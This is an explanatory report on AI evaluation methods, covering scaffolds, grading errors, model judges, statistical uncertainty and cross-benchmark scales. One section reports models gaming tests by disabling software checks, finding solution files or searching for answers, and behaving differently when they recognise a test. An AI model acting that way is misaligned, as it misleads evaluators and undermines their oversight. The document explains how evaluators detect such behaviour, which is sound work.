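### A model is not the same as a product

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions that voters ask. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Claude's rate was one in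 three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface, according to McQue's (2026) NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Meta had made a similar complaint in 2024 about an election test in which Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message. Proof News described that test in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*

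The objection is reasonable in principle. A company's app may add a system prompt, web search and filters to the model, and a voter who uses the app gets all of them. A voting guide built on the developer interface may have none of them, so testing that interface is informative about such products. The nonprofit's reply is also the right kind, because running the same questions through both the app and the developer interface shows whether the choice matters. A reader would still want to see the two error rates side by side, with the dates and settings.

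The test treated Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode as separate services, though Google runs all three. This is better than reporting one result for "Google". Similarly, "Claude was wrong a third of the time" is incomplete unless it includes the version, the interface and whether the model could search the web.

### Scaffolds

An agent's scaffold can affect its score more than the choice of model does. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper, and the agent has to reproduce some of the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran every model with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that the comparison would be fair. Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, tried Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports what happened next, and Batzner and colleagues list the costs:

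| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($332) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% ($169) | 77.8% ($87) |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than the model it replaced when run with CORE-Agent, but its score nearly doubled with Claude Code, at about half the cost. Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, so neither scaffold was better for both models. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

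Scaffolds can also change the cost of a run without changing the score. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark in Batzner and colleagues' collection, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1 percent with both Codex and OpenClaw, but the full run cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw. With a third scaffold, Cocoa Agent, it scored 36.6 percent and the run cost $342. A results table would need to list the scaffold and the cost alongside the score to show these differences.

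### Reading and grading the answers

After the model has replied, the harness still has to find the answer in the text. On a HELM test of reasoning in everyday language, the official records for the model Pythia-6.9B contain only empty replies and scores of zero. Batzner and colleagues found that the model had produced text, but every reply began with a new line, and the harness was set to cut the text off at the first new line. When the team ran the model on its own computers instead of through the hosting company used in the official run, the replies were no longer empty and some earned points. The official score therefore doesn't measure how well Pythia reasons.

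Grading rules can be too strict. CORE-Bench accepted any answer within a range based on three runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range was that single number, so an agent lost the point for a tiny rounding difference. Other tasks were vague enough that a valid interpretation counted as wrong. Kapoor's team regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online. After these changes, Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code rose from 78 to 95 percent.

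These errors had done little harm when the best agents scored around 20 percent, because agents rarely got far enough to run into them. Kapoor recommends checking a benchmark's last unsolved tasks by hand. That is good advice, but rechecking failures alone can only raise the score, so evaluators also need to read some of the successes to find undeserved passes.

Rules can also be too lenient. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so it is perfectly reliable but wrong.

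Evaluators choose last how to combine scores. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30 percent of its attempts at a task, and the evaluator lets it try five times. If the evaluator averages the attempts, the expected score is 30 percent. If one success is enough, the agent has an 83 percent chance of passing, and if all five attempts must succeed, the chance is 0.2 percent. The lenient rule suits a programmer who can test five suggestions and keep the one that works, but an airline whose agent handles real bookings needs something closer to the strict rule.

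Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, depends on whether the model's total error is divided by the number of tokens or the number of words. Batzner and colleagues report perplexities of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for Llama-2-7B, and 10.86 and 12.29 for OPT-6.7B. OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's when measured by token, but only 1.4 times when measured by word. These figures imply that Llama's tokenizer splits the text into about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT's into about 1.05. Llama's total error is therefore spread over more tokens, which makes its error per token look smaller.

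Researchers use perplexity to measure how much compression damages a model. Someone who measured the perplexity of a compressed Llama-2-7B per word and compared it with the published per-token figure of 5.47 would think the compression had ruined the model.

### Model judges

Evaluators commonly give a model judge the question, the answer and a rubric, which lists the criteria for each possible grade. A judge is cheap and its grading doesn't suffer from fatigue, but it is also an AI system, so someone has to measure its accuracy. Evaluators usually have people grade a representative sample of the same answers, then check how often the judge's grades match theirs.

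Simple agreement can be misleading. If 95 percent of the answers are good, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 95 percent of the time. The kappa statistic, which Bean and colleagues used to check their reviewers, corrects for this:

- κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge that approves everything, both kinds of agreement are 0.95, so kappa is zero.

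Caban cites a study by Gurram that compared several graders with human annotators on the same answers. The two humans agreed at a kappa of 0.835. GPT-4o mini, judging alone, reached 0.567, and a panel of three models reached 0.432. A program that searched for matching text scored 0.049, barely better than chance. Adding judges therefore doesn't guarantee better grades, because judges may make the same mistakes and weak judges can outvote a strong one.

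Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family, so Caban recommends using judges from at least two developers. The sample that people check has to resemble the answers the judge will grade. In a study of toxicity judgments across 60 language varieties, models' agreement with people differed systematically between dialects, and a check on standard English alone would have missed this. An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs in each direction can correct the overall result, as the ChatSearch team corrected for its annotators.

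Many papers provide no such evidence. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and related grading methods, and 26 of them (47 percent) reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. That share is not an estimate for the whole field, because the papers were chosen to illustrate different kinds of failure and five of them had no ratings to check. Caban also judged that 80 percent of the papers used a poor statistic or reported it badly, but this figure is less certain. Three AI models coded the same papers, and the figure ranged from 61 to 84 percent across Caban and the models. The models supported 8 to 10 percent of their codes with quotations that weren't in the papers.

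### Do scoring errors compound?

Caban's main argument, published in August 2026, is that errors multiply as an agent evaluation moves from one stage to the next. Someone first has to produce tasks that represent the ability in question. In many tests a second AI model then plays the customer or user. Finally, a person, a program or a judge grades the outcome. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes an upper limit for the whole:

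- V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulated users) × V(grading)

If the stages keep 70, 80 and 75 percent of the valid signal, at most 42 percent is left at the end. An evaluator who looked only at the grading would think the test was 75 percent valid.

There is evidence that the early stages go wrong. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. On the benchmark's retail tasks, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers also predicted real outcomes less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

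The multiplication itself is harder to defend. Caban presents it as a heuristic, not a proved theorem, and it assumes that the errors at each stage are independent. The three quantities are also of different kinds. For τ-bench, Caban bases the first on a failure rate and the second on a calibration error, and defines the third as a coefficient of agreement, so it isn't clear that their product measures anything. Errors can also offset one another, for example when an unusually difficult simulated customer is paired with a lenient judge. Caban's figures for τ-bench also combine a task score from the airline section with a user score from the retail section.

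Caban doesn't calculate a total for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper. Most of them grade with a fixed rule, such as running a set of software tests, so there is no second grader to disagree with. Agreement statistics can't show whether the rule accepts the right answers, which is the useful question for these benchmarks.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. If an agent can pass a test's tasks by doing nothing, careful grading can't make the test valid, so a high kappa for the judge is no reason to trust the overall score.

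### The same conditions or the best conditions

The CORE-Bench episode was awkward for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard because its creators had standardised the scaffold on purpose. Developers usually test their models in their own ways, and most models are never tested in the same environment. Identical conditions remove one explanation for a difference in scores and stop an evaluator from favouring one model, deliberately or not, by working harder on its prompt.

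But identical conditions can favour some models, because a prompt or scaffold developed with one model may suit that model and hamper another. Even Stanford's HELM project, which aims to standardise evaluation, made an exception when it reran MMLU to check developers' published scores. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) states that the team used the same five examples per subject for every model, and the same prompts for every model except Claude.

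The alternative is to find the best conditions for each model. This makes sense for testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because a determined attacker won't stop at the default prompt. But the score then also depends on the evaluator's skill and patience. A developer knows how its model behaves and can spend weeks on elicitation, while an outside tester may have two days. Hugging Face considered choosing whichever version of MMLU gave the highest average score, but pointed out that the Berkeley method restricts the model's answer to one of four letters, which may help weak models too much.

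Under the International Network's rule, grading should always be comparable, but prompts and settings may vary with the purpose. This distinction is often missed in the dispute. Evaluators who want to know how models respond to a particular prompt should hold it constant. Those who want to know what each model can do should adapt the prompt and record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

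This rule would have prevented the LLaMA confusion, which was mainly about grading. It doesn't settle the CORE-Bench case, where both scaffolds were legitimate and the relevant result depended on what the reader wanted to know. For a company that intends to use Claude Code, the relevant score is 78 percent, or 95 percent after regrading. For a researcher who wants to measure the model's contribution alone, neither score is enough, because the model and the scaffold no longer work independently. Evaluators should therefore publish both results. They could also give every model the same tuning budget, in hours or dollars, which would equalise the effort without requiring the same prompt for every model.

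Tuning creates a risk of its own. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on a test and reports the best result is partly selecting for luck, just as a developer does by entering many variants on Chatbot Arena. The International Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out and reading the replies.
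- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over and which alone produces the reported score.

Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. On GPQA Diamond, only 40 to 59 of the 198 questions would be left for evaluation. For a model that gets 80 percent right, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points with all the questions and 5.7 with 50. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more, so a benchmark with thousands of items could use a much smaller share for tuning. For a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole test for the final run.

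### Models that exploit or recognise a test

A model can pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. The International Network's examples include searching the internet for the answers, disabling the software checks that a program is failing, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access when the task doesn't need it and isolate the environment from everything else. Both measures make the test less representative of the job, because a programmer in an office has internet access.

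Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, such as an obviously invented company or a dilemma that is too neat. This may matter little when testing ability, but it matters more when testing whether a model follows its rules, because good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

The main defence against both problems is to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. A reader can spot a deleted check, a misunderstood instruction, a quiet refusal or a remark such as "this looks like a test". None of these is visible in an average score. The International Network advises paying particular attention to failed and unusual runs, where formatting errors and refusals turn up. But a model that cheats successfully passes, so evaluators looking for exploits also need to sample passing runs.

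Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation. A keyword search can find stock refusal phrases, and a second model can scan for cheating, but that model is another model judge and needs the same checks against human readers.

Some problems can't be found by reading a model's output. A model that memorised an answer in training can write out a convincing derivation of it. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and the International Network says that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem. Evaluators can look for it indirectly by running the same task with and without the cues that suggest a test. If the behaviour changes, the cues matter, but if it doesn't, either the cues may have no effect or the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

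## How certain a score is

Even when the prompt, scaffold and grading rule are fixed, a score depends partly on chance, because the model may answer the same question differently on another run and the benchmark could have included other questions. Only 16 percent of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so few show how much this matters. Strong claims about score differences in the other papers lack the analysis they need, although, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, those differences aren't necessarily noise.

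### Two target quantities

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes two numbers that a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but it is much less certain for generalized accuracy.

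Suppose a benchmark has n questions, the model answers each one K times, and every answer scores 0 or 1. Each question has a success rate, the share of attempts that the model would get right in the long run. Two variances describe the scores:

- B, the between-question variance, measures how much the success rates differ from question to question.
- W, the within-question variance, measures how much the score varies between attempts at the same question, averaged over all questions. For a question with success rate p it is p(1 − p), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong.

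Averaging K independent attempts divides the within-question variance by K, and averaging over n questions divides it by n as well. If the questions are fixed, there is no other source of chance. If they are a sample, the differences between them add B/n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the target, is the square root of the total:

- standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W/(nK))
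- standard error of generalized accuracy = √(B/n + W/(nK))

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 80 percent on a test the size of GPQA Diamond, with n = 198, K = 5, B = 0.12 and W = 0.04. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.5 for generalized accuracy. The 95 percent intervals, which extend about two standard errors each way, are 79 to 81 percent for these 198 questions and 75 to 85 percent for questions like them.

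The same variances show what an evaluator gets for a larger budget:

| Design | Total answers | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 198 questions, 1 attempt each | 198 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 198 questions, 5 attempts each | 990 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 198 questions, 50 attempts each | 9,900 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 990 questions, 1 attempt each | 990 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

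Repeating the questions soon stops helping with generalized accuracy, while spending the same 990 answers on new questions halves the error.

An evaluator who treats 198 questions with five attempts each as 990 independent questions would get a standard error of 1.3 points, which is twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy and half the correct figure for generalized accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this pooling. According to NIST, the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. With only one attempt per question, an evaluator can't separate W from B, so they can't calculate the narrower interval.

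Keller and colleagues let evaluators choose the target, as long as they state it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is stricter and accepts the fixed questions as a target only when those particular questions matter. A driving theory test with published questions would qualify, as would a famous open problem in mathematics. Wang criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 agent tasks, for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs. Such intervals are fine for benchmark accuracy but too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general. Most readers want to know about general ability, so generalized accuracy is the better default.

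### When the simple formulas fail

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions. When Miller allowed for this dependence, using results from Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

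The usual 95 percent interval also relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. On a test as small as a 15-problem AIME paper, a model that solves every problem gets a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known perfectly. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 80 to 100 percent in that case.

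A model judge adds another source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17 percent. Standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53 to 70 percent too small across this application and a second one on political ideology.

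Adding responses wouldn't solve this problem, because a judge that is too lenient is too lenient on all of them. Using three judges and three prompts cut the error roughly in half, at nine times the cost. Again, whether this is worth paying for depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Messing acknowledges that the corrected intervals are too wide for someone who wants only the score that a particular panel of judges would give.

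### Comparing models item by item

Suppose two models score 80 and 84 percent on the same 198 questions, with one attempt at each. If the two results came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be:

- √(0.80 × 0.20/198 + 0.84 × 0.16/198) = 0.039

Dividing the difference, 0.04, by its standard error, 0.039, gives a z-score of about 1.0. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 30 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that one is better. By convention, researchers look for a z-score of at least 1.96, which equally good models would reach 5 percent of the time.

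But both models answered the same questions. Suppose their answers compare like this:

| | Weaker model right | Weaker model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better model right | 78% | 6% | 84% |
| Better model wrong | 2% | 14% | 16% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The models tie on 92 percent of the questions, so only the other 8 percent can show which is better. Score each question +1 if only the better model is right, −1 if only the weaker one is, and 0 otherwise. Then:

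- average difference = 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04
- variance = 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04² = 0.0784
- standard error = √(0.0784/198) = 0.020
- z = 0.04/0.020 = 2.0

The paired comparison doubles the z-score because mostly the same questions are hard for both models. If a benchmark happens to have many hard questions, both scores fall together and the difference changes little.

This result still rests on only about 16 questions on which the models disagreed, of which the better model won 12 and the weaker one 4. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided 7.7 percent of the time, whereas the z-score gives about 4.4 percent. The coin-toss calculation is exact, which makes it safer for so few questions, and the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

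Readers can make a paired comparison only if evaluators publish the score for each question. If they have only two averages and their standard errors, they must use the weaker, unpaired test. Miller recommends that reports at least give the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores.

Pairing also makes repeated attempts more useful. It removes much of the variation between questions, so a larger share of the remaining noise comes from models changing their answers between attempts, which repetition can reduce. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that these changing answers were usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if two models each solve about half, their unpaired scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. Pairing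 reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Evaluators can use the same reasoning to decide in advance whether a test is worth running. In one of Miller's examples, two models' success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. With 198 questions and one attempt at each, a paired comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points. With ten attempts per question, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. If the models' answers never varied from one attempt to the next, detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 730 questions. Miller's published figures for the last two results are higher, 7.5 points and 969 questions, because the paper gives the variance of the difference as 1/9 when its assumptions imply 1/12.

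Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise. If a model's success rates on the questions in a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero makes it give its more likely answer every time, so each rate becomes either 0 or 1. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The error from a single run stays the same, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it. Wang saw something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 more of it came from the questions.

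### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which are well established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty. The probability p of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

- log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance of a right answer, a gap of 1 means 73 percent and a gap of 3 means 95 percent. The method is called "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model, but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. Averaging p over the whole curve, and not just over the questions in the benchmark, gives the generalized accuracy.

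Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The method also showed patterns in the benchmarks that an average hides. GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each one proved. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" (questions about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (questions about whether arguments are valid). Their results on individual questions were more consistent in "Penguins in a Table", but its questions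 differed more from one another. An evaluator with money for more answers would therefore gain more from repeating questions in "Formal Fallacies" and from writing new ones for "Penguins in a Table".

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version of the method assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that a question that is harder for one AI model is harder for all of them by the same amount. The first assumption fails if half the questions are trivial and the rest are nearly impossible. The second fails if one model memorised some of the answers in training. NIST says the method provides some ways to check its assumptions. Evaluators can also calculate the simple average and its wider interval, and investigate any disagreement between the two estimates.

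Mixed models are useful for more than ranking. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested AI models on the same prompts repeatedly, in different modalities and with or without web search. It used a mixed model with a separate baseline for each prompt, so that several answers to one easy prompt would not count as several independent successes.

### What the questions are a sample of

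The standard error of generalized accuracy assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a larger population, which almost never happens. Miller calls this population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Benchmark authors write the questions they can think of, take others from existing exams and discard those that are too easy for models. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that 27 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used convenience sampling for at least some of their content, taking whatever items were easy to obtain.

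*When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) raises the same problem about the agents on leaderboards. Without a defined population to sample from, or a good reason to treat the cases as interchangeable, the results apply only to the agents tested and can't support claims about future submissions. By the same argument, the score on 198 questions would apply only to those questions.

This objection is correct, but the wider interval is still useful because it shows roughly how much a score might change if the same authors wrote a new set of questions in the same way. A two-point lead that could easily disappear with new questions is poor evidence for any broader claim. The interval is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty because it leaves out any bias from how the authors chose their questions. Adding more questions chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without removing that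 bias.

Some evaluators can avoid the problem by drawing a random sample. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) discusses researchers who use a language model to decide which abstracts are relevant to a literature review. If they have already labelled every abstract for that review, they have the whole population and no sampling error to report. If they label a random subset to decide whether to trust the model with the rest, they need to report an interval, which refers to a definite population. A company could also randomly sample its own customer queries or contracts.

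### Average accuracy and consistency

Even a precise estimate of average accuracy doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on the same task, which users care about. Suppose two agents both succeed on 80 percent of attempts. The first always completes the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has an 80 percent chance on every task. For the first agent, all the variance is between tasks (B = 0.16, W = 0), and for the second it is all within tasks (B = 0, W = 0.16). If a customer picks a task and needs it done correctly five times in a row, the first agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding and the second only 33 percent.

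*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much requiring repeated success affects the scores of 18 recent models. Its benchmark has 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every prompt six times and estimated from those runs the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. A model that gets one prompt right five times out of six and never misses the other three scores only one-third for that family.

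The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure. The last column here shows what the strict score would be if every try failed independently at the model's average rate:

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, if failures were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
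| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

All five models scored much higher than they would have if their failures had been independent, because their mistakes were concentrated on particular prompts. The strict score therefore measures a mixture of accuracy and consistency. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts on which a model was consistently wrong, failing all six times, and the other half came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

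The strict score is also less certain than the average. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 95 percent interval is plus or minus 1.5 points for a single try and 4.3 points for all 16.

Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the team had finished collecting data. People working without tools answered 91 percent of the original prompts correctly on a single try, but nobody measured how they would do on 16 tries in a row.

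Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make reliability an objective of evaluation alongside capability. By "reliability" it means four properties of the AI system, not of the test: consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rewording, the ability to predict its own failures, and limits on how much harm those failures do. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of the first three properties improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary and are recommending their own framework, but their argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on the rest of that framework.

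NIST's draft presents the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement. This would make agent tests several times more expensive. But with a single attempt per task, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent fails the same fifth of its tasks every time or a different fifth. If the same tasks always fail, a company could assign them to people instead.

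## Comparing scores from different tests

A paired comparison works only if both models answered the same questions. Models from different years, or from developers that favour different benchmarks, often have no test in common. Educational testers have the same problem when students sit different exams, so they developed item response models to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

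### One ability, two scores

A common version gives the probability P that a model answers an item correctly:

- P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, as in the simple mixed model, and a gap of 0 again means a 50 percent chance. The new term, a, is the discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. The simple mixed model sets it to 1.

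Suppose a model has an ability of 1. It takes an easy test, on which every item has b = 0, and a hard one, on which every item has b = 2. If a = 1 throughout, its expected scores are:

- easy test: 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 73 percent
- hard test: 1/(1 + exp(1)) = 27 percent

The same ability produces both scores. The formula also shows why percentage points are a poor unit of progress. On the easy test, improving from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises the score from 50 to 73 percent, but improving from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95 to 98. On the hard test, the improvement from 3 to 4 raises the score from 73 to 88 percent.

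### Linking two tests

Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the predictions, so adding 5 to every θ and every b would change nothing. Each test therefore has an arbitrary zero point, and also an arbitrary unit, until something connects it to another test. Making that connection is called linking. In this invented example, model Y took both tests:

| | Test A | Test B |
| --- | --- | --- |
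| Model X | 50% | not tested |
| Model Y | 73% | 27% |
| Model Z | not tested | 50% |

1. Use test A as the reference, with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.
2. Calculate the abilities of the models that took it. X has an ability of 0 and Y has an ability of 1.
3. Use the shared model to place test B. Y's 27 percent puts it one unit below the difficulty of test B, which must therefore be 2.
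4. Place the remaining model. Z scored 50 percent on test B, so its ability is 2, and it should score about 88 percent on test A.

This assumes that test B also has a discrimination of 1. With a second shared model, the evaluator could estimate the discrimination, and with more, could check whether the formula fits.

Tests can also share questions. If test B includes some questions from test A, the difficulty of those questions is already known, so a new model's answers to them place it on test A's scale. This fails if the shared questions have leaked into training data, because newer models will then look more able than they are.

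A small overlap makes the link imprecise. If Y's 27 percent comes from 50 questions, the 95 percent interval is roughly 15 to 39 percent, and test B's difficulty could be from 1.4 to 2.8. Z's ability is equally uncertain, and giving Z more questions from test B would not reduce that uncertainty.

A link can also mislead if the tests measure different things. Suppose test A covers mathematics, test B covers programming, and Y's developer trained it heavily on programming. Y might then score 50 percent on test B, which would put the test's difficulty at 1 and Z's ability at 1 instead of 2. Using several shared models from different developers would expose the problem, because their scores would produce conflicting difficulties for test B. Zhu's factor analysis addressed how far one number can represent capability.

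### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind linked 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They treated each benchmark like a single large item, with its own difficulty and slope, and found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. To keep enough overlap, they left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

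On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. The numbers mean little by themselves, so the researchers suggest using the gap between two familiar models as a unit. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. The public index uses the same method but rescales the numbers, so recent models score above 160.

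The method assumes that one number describes each model, but some scores don't fit this assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is also hard to estimate. A model four units below a test's difficulty should score 1.8 percent, and one five units below should score 0.7 percent. These scores are hard to tell apart on a short test. For this reason, the researchers think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

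### Scales based on what tasks demand

An evaluator using an item response model infers how hard a question is from AI models' failures on it. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate what each question demands. They wrote 18 rubrics covering kinds of ability and knowledge. Ratings on each rubric start at zero and have no upper limit in principle. The quantum question from GPQA Diamond would presumably rate high for knowledge of natural science and low for social understanding.

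The ratings connect the tests, so the tests do not need to share any models or items. An evaluator can rate a new benchmark before any model has tried it, and can check whether a test labeled as reasoning mostly demands knowledge. A question's rating does not change as AI improves. Each model gets a profile of abilities instead of one number. Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether models would succeed on individual questions, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks, and reported high predictive power.

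The approach assumes that a rating of 3 for logical reasoning means the same thing in a legal question as in a physics problem, and that the demands in the rubrics are the ones that make questions hard for AI. *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of these dimensions to choose smaller sets of test questions, had GPT-4o rate every question from 0 to 5. As with any model judge, its ratings need to be checked against human ratings.

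### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the difficulty of software tasks by timing skilled people as they attempt them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

METR's original calculation is close to the item response formula, with the base-2 logarithm of the human time in place of b, so each doubling of the time adds one unit of difficulty. An invented model with θ = 6 and a = 0.5 would have a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It should complete 73 percent of 16-minute tasks and 80 percent of tasks that take people about 9 minutes, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can reliably complete an hour-long task.

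METR (2026) explains that the horizon describes how much human labour a model can replace at a 50 percent success rate, and that models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for an hour.

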